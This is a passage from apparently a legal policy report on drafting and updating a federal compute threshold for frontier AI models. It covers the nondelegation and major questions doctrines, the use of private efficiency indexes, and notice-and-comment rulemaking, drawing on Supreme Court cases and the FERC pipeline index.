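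Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, went further in *Chevron by Any Other Name* (2024), arguing that courts could bring back much of the old deference by treating broad statutory words as delegations. Roberts's own examples partly support him, because they include words as broad as "appropriate". In a chart of selected statutes, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2024), which favours limited regulation, lists the agency's power over the phrase "necessary and appropriate" in the *Loper Bright* fisheries law as implied authority before the decision and express authority after it.

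Those who read delegations narrowly argue that if every vague word were a delegation, agencies would regain the presumption that the Court rejected when it abandoned Chevron. Roberts wrote that courts have the least reason to give way to an agency when the question is how much power the agency has. Jordan quoted this passage and required the department to point to explicit authority. He read each part of the overtime clause as a limit on the department, including the words about timing and procedure.

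It remains unclear whether a flexible word is enough on its own. In both of the Court's examples of flexible wording, Congress also named the person whose judgment counted. The water pollution statute refers to "the judgment of the Administrator" of the Environmental Protection Agency, and the power plant statute tells the agency to regulate if the Administrator finds it "appropriate and necessary". A statute that covers models trained with "an appropriate amount of computation" would therefore be much riskier than one that covers models above the amount "the Secretary finds appropriate".

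Congress could also try to restore Chevron for one statute by ordering courts to accept any reasonable agency interpretation. The Court's decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can amend. But according to the Cato Institute, the challengers in *Loper Bright* also argued that deference violates Article III of the Constitution, which gives judicial power to the courts. A deference clause would probably face the same argument. Expressly authorizing the agency to set the compute threshold achieves the same practical result with less risk.

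### Wording the grant

A grant of authority that takes account of these cases could look like this:

> (a) A frontier model is a model trained with more than the threshold amount of computation. The threshold amount is 10^26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce sets another amount under subsection (b).
>
> (b) Every year the Secretary shall set the threshold amount by rule. The Secretary shall divide 10^26 by the efficiency gain since January 1, 2026, as measured by the index under subsection (c), and shall consider no other factor. The amount may rise or fall but may not go above 10^26 or below 10^24.
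>
> (c) The Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology shall publish an index every year of the reduction in computation needed to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations on January 1, 2026. The Director shall use the benchmarks and methods the Director finds appropriate for that purpose.
>
> (d) If a court sets aside a new threshold amount, the previous amount applies.

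No court has tested this text, but it avoids the weaknesses that judges found in the motor and overtime statutes.

"Shall set by rule" closely resembles the nuclear clause the Court gave as an example. It directs the Secretary to choose a number, so it contains no term for which a judge could find a best meaning instead. "Shall" also creates a duty to act. If the clause said "may", the agency could leave the threshold at 10^26 indefinitely by doing nothing.

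Under Jordan's reasoning, the words "by rule" would require a separate proposal and public comment period for each yearly change, even though subsection (b) leaves only the arithmetic open to comment. If Congress wants the Secretary to just publish the new figure, as the Federal Trade Commission does for merger notification thresholds, it should replace "by rule" with "by notice in the Federal Register." It should also expressly exempt the update from notice and comment, because the overtime cases suggest that courts will not infer the exemption.

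The clause also has to establish who decides. Two agencies with overlapping powers could publish different thresholds, and even under Chevron, an agency received no deference on a statute that another agency administered. The text above gives the Secretary power over the threshold and the Director a separate power over the index. The Director has to exercise judgment about benchmarks and outliers, so subsection (c) uses the flexible word "appropriate" and attaches it to a named official. A developer could still challenge the Director's reasons but could not easily argue that a court should choose the benchmarks.

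Congress also has to decide how much an agency may change. The "set of technical conditions" that Executive Order 14110 left to Commerce could have included measures other than compute, whereas the final version of SB 1047 let a state agency change only the compute figures. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Broad powers are more useful if training compute stops being a good measure of capability, but they leave an agency with more choices to defend. Congress could grant the power to adopt another measure in a separate section with its own criteria, so that a successful challenge to that power would be less likely to affect the yearly update.

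The agency also needs authority to define which computation counts toward the threshold. The sample clause does not specify whether fine-tuning counts, or whether a developer must include the compute behind a larger model whose output it used for training. Without a definition, a judge would decide both questions as matters of statutory meaning. Congress could answer them itself or add that the Secretary "shall define by rule the computation that counts as training". Delegating the definition would let it follow changes in training methods, and would give the Secretary discretion here even if the yearly division involved none.

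The grant should also specify whether the agency may raise the threshold, lower it, or both. The EU act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as developments that may justify an amendment, although the first is a reason to lower a threshold and the second can be a reason to raise it. An American statute that listed both without ranking them would let an agency move the threshold either way, and a challenger could argue in either case that the agency had given too little weight to the other reason. The sample clause allows the threshold to rise only if the index itself changes, for example after researchers correct an earlier estimate.

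The measure should be clearly connected to the law's purpose. Jordan objected that the overtime index tracked pay while the exemption was about duties. Subsection (c) avoids the same objection by describing the index in terms of the performance that Congress wants to regulate. This description also gives the agency some of the guidance, called an intelligible principle, that the Constitution requires for a delegation.

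If Congress ordered yearly updates, a developer also could not argue that an update came too soon after the last one. Because "from time to time" sets no schedule, Jordan looked at past practice and found an average of about nine years between overtime rules. He noted that the 2024 increase came only five years after the previous one.

The fallback in subsection (d) establishes which threshold applies if a court sets aside an update. SB 1047 had a similar provision for the period before the state agency first acted, but it did not cover later updates that were set aside. Without such a fallback, developers and the agency might disagree about whether the previous threshold or the original 10^26 applied while the agency prepared a replacement.

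## Staying within the constitutional limits on delegation

Even when a statute clearly says which official may change a compute threshold, the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give that official. Article I gives Congress all federal legislative power, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from passing that power on. A developer could use the doctrine to challenge the grant of authority itself. If the challenge succeeded, all updates made under the grant would be invalid, and the threshold would return to the number Congress enacted.

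Under current law, a clause that lowers a threshold according to an index runs little risk of exceeding the constitutional limits on delegation. The risk grows if the agency may also weigh competing policy reasons, replace compute with another measure, or adopt a figure that a private organisation calculated.

### The intelligible-principle test

Officials use some judgment in carrying out any statute, so courts need a way to distinguish carrying out a law from making one. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges check whether Congress made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its power. They also check whether the standards are definite enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency followed them.

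Congress has failed the "intelligible principle" test only twice, both times in 1935. One provision let the President ban the transport of petroleum products without giving any criterion for when or how. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country with almost no standards. The Supreme Court has since accepted very loose guidance, including instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates.

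The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test in detail in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a dispute about telephone subsidies. In 1996 Congress required telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not set an amount or a rate, but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what is "sufficient" to support the subsidies.

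Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier pays that share of its own revenue. The share for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax and that the share should be zero. The Fifth Circuit held the scheme unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in June 2025.

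Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, first considered how much money the FCC could raise. An amount is sufficient for a purpose if it is adequate or necessary to achieve it, so the word "sufficient" sets a floor and a ceiling without giving a number. The FCC may not collect less than the subsidies cost or much more. She illustrated the ceiling with an example from the oral argument, in which a friend who is asked to order a sufficient amount of food for five people and orders 500 boxes of pizza has not followed the instructions.

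The ceiling would do little to constrain the FCC if the agency could spend the money on anything. Kagan found that Congress had also limited what the FCC could fund, by naming the beneficiaries and restricting the subsidies to affordable services that are essential to education, health or safety and that a substantial majority of residential customers already have.

Congress also described universal service as "an evolving level" of service, which the challengers saw as permission for the FCC to redefine its own task. Kagan disagreed, and her reasons apply to any rule that must keep up with technology. If Congress had defined the service as a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could fund different services over time because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same.

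### Whether Congress must set a numerical limit

The challengers wanted a special rule for statutes that raise money, under which Congress would have to set a rate, a cap or something equivalent. The majority refused to adopt it. The Court had already rejected separate rules for taxes in 1928 and 1989, and the challengers' rule would have endangered the statutes that fund the Federal Reserve Board and federal deposit insurance, which contain no such number. A number can also be a poor safeguard, since the rule would have allowed Congress to let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion but made a statute with strict limits in words unconstitutional.

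Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He considered the payments a tax and knew of no case in which the Court had let an agency tax domestically without a rate set by Congress. He would have required a rate or, perhaps, a cap on the total. He argued that even an absurdly high cap has value because members of Congress have to defend it to voters.

Gorsuch also doubted that the statute's wording had limited the FCC. Carriers' contributions had risen from less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025. He conceded that part of the rise came from shrinking telephone revenue, but he calculated that the fund's spending had nearly doubled after inflation. The majority started from 1999, when all the new programmes were running, and found a much smaller increase, from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

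Gorsuch's other objection was that the majority had rewritten the law. Congress had told the FCC to "consider" the criteria for a service, and for years the FCC had maintained that a service did not have to meet all of them. The majority nevertheless read the criteria as mandatory, which helped it uphold the statute. Drafters who want criteria to bind an agency should make them explicitly mandatory rather than rely on a sympathetic court. The sample clause in the previous section avoids the problem because the Secretary "shall divide" the old threshold by the efficiency gain and "shall consider no other factor".

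### Applying the test to an indexed threshold

The sample clause has a clear policy of continuing to cover models that perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations on January 1, 2026. Its boundaries are the formula and the range from 10^24 to 10^26. Anyone with the published index can check the Secretary's result. Any threshold above or below the calculated figure would violate the statute, so the formula also limits the Secretary in both directions, as the word "sufficient" limits the FCC.

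The numerical range could not replace the formula. If Congress let the Secretary choose any threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 and gave no reason for preferring one to another, the Secretary could still change the threshold a hundredfold at will. That statute would have the same defect as the $5 trillion example. A court might find enough guidance elsewhere in the statute, but Congress can avoid the doubt by keeping the formula.

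*J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), which introduced the intelligible-principle test, is also the closest precedent for an indexed number. Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on the chemical barium dioxide. It let the President raise or lower the tariff by up to half where necessary to offset a measured difference in production costs between the United States and competing countries. The Court unanimously upheld the arrangement.

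A compute clause also combines a starting number, a measured quantity and limits on the change, but the limits have to be much wider. A threshold of 10^26 that could fall only by half would reach its minimum of 5 × 10^25 in less than eight months if efficiency tripled every year. A developer could argue that *Hampton* approved only small adjustments.

The majority in *Consumers' Research* said that *Hampton* had not depended on a numerical rate or cap, but Gorsuch thinks the limits and required findings of fact made the tariff statute acceptable. He adds that tariffs may raise different delegation questions from domestic taxes. Congress could make the compute clause more like the tariff statute by capping each yearly reduction.

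In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a statute under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court read "requisite" to mean neither lower nor higher than necessary. It also explained that an agency needs more guidance as its power grows, so Congress has to provide much more for rules that affect the entire national economy than for a narrow technical matter, such as which grain elevators count as "country elevators".

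A compute threshold is a technical definition that also determines who has to obey the rest of the law. A developer would reach a threshold of 10^24 operations with a hundredth of the compute needed to reach 10^26, so the law could apply to many more companies. If the statute set no floor, the Secretary's power would grow with every reduction, and so would the amount of guidance that *Whitman* requires from Congress.

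The duties attached to the threshold also matter. The power to decide who must report is much smaller than the power to decide who needs a government licence to train a model, so if Congress creates a licensing system, it should give more instructions about the index, such as which abilities the benchmarks have to test.

A challenger to the sample clause would probably attack the Director's power to choose the benchmarks and methods that the Director "finds appropriate for that purpose". Courts read such words in context. The Supreme Court has held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the purposes of that statute. The purpose here is specific, since the Director must measure how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

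Uncertainty in the index should not invalidate the delegation either. The majority accepted that budgeting is inexact and that the FCC may collect slightly too much in one quarter and compensate in the next. Calculating a compute threshold from a fixed base date similarly allows later updates to correct earlier errors. But the FCC's errors are probably small compared with the disagreement among published efficiency estimates, so Congress has more reason to specify how the Director should measure efficiency.

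### The stricter test in Gorsuch's Gundy dissent

Gorsuch proposed a stricter approach in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The Institute for Law and AI summarises it as requiring Congress to make "all the relevant policy decisions" and leave agencies only the task of "filling up the details". Gorsuch also accepts statutes whose effect depends on executive fact-finding, and cites the tariff in *Hampton* as an example. He would let Congress assign the President some non-legislative powers, especially in foreign affairs, but this would not help much with a domestic compute threshold.

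The Court has not adopted this approach. Four justices signalled support for a stronger doctrine in 2019, but the *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) describes the 2025 decision as another disappointment for supporters of a stronger doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had earlier seemed open to such a change, joined the majority. He wrote that the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference had already reduced many of the concerns about broad delegations.

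Gorsuch applied the existing test in 2025 because the challengers did not ask for a new one, but he wrote that the Court should return to the older limits "[s]omeday, soon". Congress may want a threshold clause to last ten years or more, so it is worth checking which designs would also meet those limits.

Whether the delegation is constitutional depends largely on whether the efficiency gain is a fact or a policy choice. Once the index exists, the gain looks like a fact, and the agency can calculate the new threshold by division. Justice Gorsuch does not object to such calculations. In his 2025 dissent, he cited aircraft inspection fees, which an agency sets by dividing the total cost of inspections by the number of aircraft. He wrote that this leaves the agency little to do "except arithmetic".

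But the decisions behind the index are harder to describe as findings of fact. A developer could argue that whoever chooses the benchmarks and the kind of progress to measure is deciding how far the law reaches. Congress can weaken this argument by choosing the kind of progress and the relevant abilities itself and leaving the agency to measure them.

The following assessments are predictions, since no court has ruled on any of these designs.

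| Design | Intelligible-principle test | Gorsuch's *Gundy* test |
|---|---|---|
| Congress divides the threshold by three every January | No delegation | No delegation |
| An official applies a formula to an index whose method Congress has fixed | Passes | Passes |
| An official applies a formula to an index whose benchmarks an agency chooses | Passes | Probably passes if Congress defines the performance to match |
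| An agency sets the threshold after weighing efficiency, risk and costs to small firms | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| An agency changes the threshold or the measure "as needed" | Depends on guidance elsewhere in the statute | Probably fails |

The fourth design would let an agency weigh the reasons for raising a threshold against those for lowering it. Gorsuch thinks this kind of instruction gives almost no guidance when the goals compete and Congress has not ranked them. In his 2025 dissent he compared it to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Congress could improve the design by making efficiency the main criterion and letting the agency depart from it only if it makes specified findings.

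### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts reject an agency's claim to power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorized it. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected an EPA rule on carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The doctrine affects how judges read a statute, whereas a nondelegation ruling invalidates the grant of power itself. Congress can satisfy the major questions doctrine by writing clearly, but a clear grant can still violate the nondelegation doctrine if it gives the agency too little guidance.

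The justices disagree about how far the nondelegation doctrine extends. In his 2025 concurrence, Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the President flexibility. If courts accepted that exception, an agency could rely on broader wording in AI laws that Congress might justify by the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

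The Court considered such an argument in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court held 6–3 that the Act did not authorize the tariffs.

The six justices in the majority agreed about the text but split over the major questions doctrine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine, and Reason (2026) reports that Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him. Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and can apply when foreign affairs are involved. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson found the statute's ordinary meaning sufficient to decide the case.

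Only three justices therefore endorsed Roberts's statements about emergencies and foreign affairs, and those statements do not bind lower courts as a majority holding would. The question Kavanaugh raised remains open, so a drafter cannot assume that a national security purpose will protect an agency from the doctrine, or that the doctrine will always apply.

The ruling also suggests what a safe delegation looks like. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA* quotes the observation that when Congress delegated tariff powers in the past, it did so "in explicit terms, and subject to strict limits", such as caps on the amount and duration. A clause that orders the Secretary to set a threshold by formula, within fixed upper and lower limits, fits this description. If a clause only lets the Secretary "regulate" frontier models, the Secretary would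 have to persuade a court that "regulate" includes the power to set a threshold.

A yearly reduction may not count as a major question. Lowering a reporting threshold from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25, to reflect one year of 3x progress, would probably affect only some additional developers. An agency that used a vague statute to bring university laboratories into a licensing system would be in a much weaker position. An explicit formula gives the Secretary a good answer in either case, because Congress ordered the calculation and chose the limits.

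The *Harvard Law Review* comment predicted that the tariff challengers would find it easier to win on statutory interpretation than on the nondelegation doctrine, and the Court did decide the case by interpreting the statute. Courts could treat a grant of power over AI compute thresholds the same way. A judge who is uncomfortable with a broad grant can interpret it narrowly without declaring it unconstitutional. The agency then keeps its power over the threshold but may lose other powers under the grant.

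### Switching from compute to capabilities

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this risk with a hypothetical federal licensing law. Congress uses the wording of Executive Order 14110 and tells the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to define the "set of technical conditions" for frontier models and update it as needed. The bureau sets a compute threshold and updates it regularly. Ten years later, developers discover a new kind of AI system that reaches the most advanced capabilities with little training compute. The bureau adds a capability threshold to cover it, and a developer sues.

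The bureau would have a strong textual argument. A capability test is a technical condition, and Congress expected the conditions to change. If Congress had wanted only a compute threshold, it could have written one. The bureau could also point out that Congress left the wording open because nobody could predict how the technology would develop. Kagan made a similar argument for broad wording in her *West Virginia* dissent, saying that the Clean Air Act would soon have become obsolete without flexibility for the agency.

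The developer would answer that the bureau was claiming a new and much larger power. For ten years companies had needed a licence only if they exceeded a number they could calculate before training, but the new rule might require one because of test results they would see only after training. The Institute for Law and AI thinks a court inclined toward deregulation might not accept the general wording as clear authorization for this change.

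The developer's argument is weaker if the first rule already combined compute with other measures, because the capability test would then be a smaller departure from past practice. But an agency cannot rely on its early rules to create power that Congress did not grant. Congress can deal with the problem more reliably by describing the change in advance:

> If the Director finds that developers can match the performance described in subsection (c) with fewer than 10^24 operations, the Secretary may by rule define frontier models by that performance, using tests that the Director publishes.

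This provision would explicitly authorize the change, which addresses the major questions doctrine. It also sets a policy and a boundary, since the Secretary could not choose a different level of performance. A judge who followed Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent might accept it too, because the new power depends on a fact that the Director must find. Such a judge might still object to the Director's choice of tests, but Congress could reduce that risk by listing the abilities the tests must cover.

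*Consumers' Research* gives Congress another reason to keep this power in a separate section from the yearly update. The majority upheld the main subsidy programme without ruling on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services. It left those provisions undecided because the challengers had made no specific arguments against them. Gorsuch took this as a sign that the provisions were in doubt.

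### Adopting an index from a private body

The best-known estimates of algorithmic efficiency come from private organisations such as Epoch AI. If Congress or an agency used their figures to set a legal threshold, a developer could challenge it under the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private parties from exercising governmental power.

Two Supreme Court decisions about coal illustrate the limits on delegation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. Congress then passed a new statute that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or modify. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the agency made the decisions and supervised the boards.

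In *Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the same distinction to a private company that helps the FCC calculate the carriers' payments. The company, a non-profit owned by an association of carriers, adds up carriers' revenue forecasts and estimates the cost of the subsidies. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and writes the rules it must follow, and the company has to ask the FCC when those rules are unclear.

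The company submits its cost estimates at least 60 days before the quarter begins. The FCC reviews them, revises them if necessary, and calculates and publishes the carriers' share. It then has 14 days to change the figure before its regulations treat the figure as approved.

The challengers objected that the FCC almost always accepted the company's estimates. Kagan considered this irrelevant as long as the estimates could not take effect without the FCC's consent, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate could have innocent explanations, such as informal discussions before the estimates were submitted or the narrowness of the company's task.

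If a statute divided 10^26 by "the efficiency gain most recently published by Epoch AI", a new estimate would change developers' legal duties without any official's consent, which the Court relied on the FCC to prevent. The statute's defenders could distinguish *Carter Coal*, where the coal producers competed with one another, because Epoch AI does not compete with the developers. But the clause would carry a constitutional risk that Congress can easily avoid.

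Congress can safely incorporate a private document that already exists, because it can read the document before voting. The small-motor statute, for example, refers to a 1987 industry publication. If Congress wrote a rate from a 2025 Epoch AI paper into a statute, it would be adopting that rate as its own. The constitutional risk arises when a statute adopts in advance whatever figures a private body will publish later.

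An agency can use future private estimates if it remains responsible for the result. Congress could add the following sentence to the provision on the index:

> The Director may use estimates from private organisations, but shall review them, may change them, and shall publish the index as the Director's own determination.

The statute should give the Director a fixed period for the review, as the FCC has. If the Director misses the deadline, the previous compute index should stay in place, and the privately proposed figure should not take effect. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats a figure as approved if the FCC does not act within 14 days, but only because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the figure before that period began.

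Epoch AI would be more independent of the National Institute of Standards and Technology than the telephone company is of the FCC, because the institute would not appoint Epoch AI's board or approve its budget. This independence probably matters less if the Director only uses Epoch AI's published research as evidence. If the institute instead hired Epoch AI to produce the index every year, it should specify the method in the contract and require Epoch AI to refer unresolved questions to the Director. Some of those questions, such as whether to exclude a model whose training compute looks wrong, could change the threshold substantially.

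Some objections to private bodies remain undecided. Gorsuch noted that most of the telephone company's directors represent carriers or groups that benefit from the subsidies. Some outside parties thought this might violate due process, but the challengers did not raise this argument. A developer could make a similar argument about an index paid for by one of its competitors, so the Director should require outside contributors to disclose their funding.

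The challengers also did not pursue the argument that Congress never authorized the FCC to use the company. The sample sentence addresses that argument in advance for a compute index.

The Fifth Circuit had ruled against the FCC on the theory that Congress's broad grant of power to the agency and the agency's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court rejected this theory because the two doctrines involved address different problems. One restricts Congress from giving legislative power to agencies, and the other restricts private parties from exercising government power. A developer who challenges an indexed threshold therefore has to show that either the agency's power or the private body's role is unlawful by itself.

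## Updating by notice-and-comment rulemaking

A federal agency that sets a compute threshold by rule normally has to use notice-and-comment rulemaking each time it changes the number. This often takes most of a year or longer, which is too slow for an annual update. An agency can avoid this delay by using the full procedure once to adopt a method of calculation and then publishing only the results, but it has to keep to the method. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which limits oil pipeline prices with an index of this kind, changed the index in 2022 without a new round of comments and lost in court two years later.

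### From proposal to effective date

Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews drafts of significant rules before the public sees them. Significant rules include those that raise new legal or policy issues or have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. A threshold that determines which AI developers a law covers would probably qualify. The office has up to 90 days to review a draft, which it can extend, and it also reviews the final rule. Since 2025, the review has also covered independent agencies that were previously exempt.

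Agencies withdraw some drafts during review. On February 26, 2026, the office listed a Commerce Department draft on AI chip exports as under review, and on March 13 the department withdrew it. A former official cited in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* thought the withdrawal likely reflected disagreement within the administration.

If the draft goes forward, the agency publishes it in the *Federal Register*, cites its legal authority for the rule, and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but the 1993 order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The agency then considers the comments and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule usually cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

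The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires the agency, as a last step before a rule takes effect, to send it to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A major rule, generally one with an annual effect of at least $100 million, cannot take effect for 60 days.

| Step | Legal requirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of the proposal | Up to 90 days, extendable | Commerce withdrew its chip draft after 15 days |
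| Public comments | No fixed minimum, 60 days recommended | Commerce allowed 30 days for its 2024 AI reporting proposal |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | No general time limit | FERC took about three months for its 2026 index |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days, extendable | |
| Congressional review and delayed effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | FERC delayed its 2026 order by 60 days |

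FERC set its latest oil pipeline index quickly. According to its *Five-Year Review of the Oil Pipeline Index* (2026), FERC issued the proposal on November 20, 2025, and accepted comments until January 20, 2026. It published the final order in late April, and the order took effect 60 days later, about seven months after the proposal. FERC had already done five such reviews with the same basic method, so an agency calculating its first compute threshold would probably need more time.

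With a 60-day comment period, two full White House reviews and a 60-day delay, the procedure takes 300 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and respond to comments. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold calculated at the start would be about 2.5 times too high by the end. The agency could add newer data along the way, but if those data substantially affect the result, commenters need a chance to examine them, which may mean another round of comment.

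Congress can also cancel a rule by passing a resolution of disapproval, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is subject to the President's veto. Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own administration's rules, so the risk is highest after a change of administration, when a new Congress can still cancel rules issued in the previous administration's last months. After a successful resolution, the agency may not issue a rule in "substantially the same" form without new legislation. What counts as substantially the same remains largely unsettled. If Congress cancelled one annual update, developers could argue that the next one, produced by the same formula, was substantially the same. The statute that creates the threshold should therefore specify that cancelling one update does not prevent later ones.

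### Commerce's 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began this procedure in September 2024, when it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then send them questions on topics such as cybersecurity, control of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests, and they would have 30 days to answer. A separate threshold covered large computing clusters. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering its survey.

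The proposal also answered some of the questions about counting compute that Heim and Koessler had identified as open. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. Counting the pair as one operation would halve the compute reported for the same run.

BIS expected to revise the technical conditions "as necessary and appropriate" but proposed no formula, schedule or list of factors for doing so. Because the 10^26 figure was in the text of the proposed regulation, every change would have required another rulemaking. BIS also told small businesses that future updates might limit the number of additional companies covered, which suggests the threshold would rise. If BIS had later lowered the threshold to account for efficiency gains, a developer could have cited that statement to challenge the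 change.

Comments closed on October 11, 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal three months later, and Commerce appears not to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The proposal also rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about the industrial base "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". BIS used this power in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as AI developers, and a later administration could do so again without setting any threshold. Starting with a new proposal would be a safer way to revive the rule, since the 2024 comments addressed a revoked order and models that developers have since surpassed.

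### What the record must contain

A final rule must also survive arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a judge checks the agency's reasoning against the record it had when it decided. The agency can't later defend the rule with reasons it did not give at the time.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then cancelled the requirement because manufacturers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court set the cancellation aside, in part because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said an agency may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignore an important aspect of the problem, give an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reach a result too implausible to be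 a matter of expert judgment.

The statute determines which factors are relevant. Under the sample clause in the earlier section on drafting, the Secretary divides 10^26 by the efficiency gain and considers nothing else, so the Secretary could not lawfully choose a smaller reduction to spare small firms. If the statute tells the agency to set an "appropriate" threshold, costs become relevant. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before deciding that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary".

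The record for an efficiency index should contain the list of models, their benchmark scores, their training compute and the code for the calculation. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal rules, faulted the Federal Communications Commission for relying on staff studies that it had published with parts blacked out. An index could easily raise the same problem, because the best compute figures would come from confidential company reports. BIS, for example, promised confidentiality for the answers it wanted to collect in 2024. An agency could publish its results with and without the confidential data, or use those data only to check an index built from public estimates. A court might accept a summary in place of the raw figures, but the agency should explain why it cannot release more.

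The agency also has to explain why it chose one published rate over another. The fact that 6x a year lies between 3x and 10x would be a weak reason for choosing it. The agency should connect the choice to the statute, for example by showing that Congress wanted to follow the most efficient developers and that the chosen estimate measures their progress.

A rule can survive in court even if the data behind it are weak. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld looser media ownership rules despite thin evidence on how they would affect minority and female ownership. The commission had acknowledged the gaps and asked the public for better data. An agency that publishes an index with a wide margin of error should do the same and explain how it chose a figure within the margin.

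An agency's answers to comments matter as much as its calculation. FERC set an index in December 2000, and in 2002 the D.C. Circuit sent it back because FERC had not adequately addressed some pipelines' concerns. FERC issued a new order in 2003, and the court upheld it in 2004, when most of the index's five-year period was over. Developers will probably object to individual benchmarks, particular compute estimates and the treatment of outliers, and the agency should answer each objection that could change the result. It should also count the harmless models that a lower threshold would cover, as the overtime litigation suggests.

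If the agency later changes its method, it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it needs a fuller explanation if people have relied on the old policy. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so the rule should specify which threshold applies to a run that begins before a change and ends after it.

### Using one rulemaking to fix the method

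In a two-stage design, the agency first takes comments on the formula, the data sources, the treatment of outliers and the schedule. It later applies these choices to new data and announces each updated threshold in a notice. Commenters can affect every future threshold, but only while the method is open for comment. Congress should authorize the second stage explicitly, since a Texas judge rejected automatic updates to the overtime salary threshold under a statute that referred to repeated regulations.

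In 1992 Congress told FERC to create a "simplified and generally applicable" way to set oil pipeline rates. FERC's index lets each pipeline raise its rate ceiling every July by the annual change in the Producer Price Index for Finished Goods, a government measure of the prices producers receive, plus or minus a fixed adjustment. FERC reconsiders the adjustment every five years with public comments. In the years between, it publishes the annual figure, and pipelines use it to calculate their new ceilings.

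The five-yearly calculation resembles an efficiency index. FERC computes how much each pipeline's costs per barrel-mile have changed over five years, then removes the same number of pipelines from the top and bottom to exclude outliers. It averages the median, the mean and the volume-weighted mean, and subtracts the change in producer prices over the same period. The result is the adjustment for the next five years. The economist Alfred Kahn developed the method, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld its use more than once.

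### The oil pipeline index case

FERC began a review in June 2020 and adopted an adjustment of +0.78% on December 17, more than it had proposed. If producer prices rose by 3%, a rate ceiling of $100 could rise to $103.78. The adjustment depended heavily on two data choices, which FERC describes in *Supplemental Review of the Oil Pipeline Index Level* (2025). FERC kept the middle 80% of pipelines after removing outliers, and it adjusted some pipelines' cost figures to remove the effect of a 2018 change in its tax policy.

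The pipelines and their customers, known as shippers, both asked for a rehearing, in which an agency reconsiders its own order. The pipelines wanted minor changes to the data source, while the shippers challenged the main choices. FERC did not let either side comment on the other's request. The new index took effect on July 1, 2021, while the requests were pending, and 201 pipelines filed rates under it.

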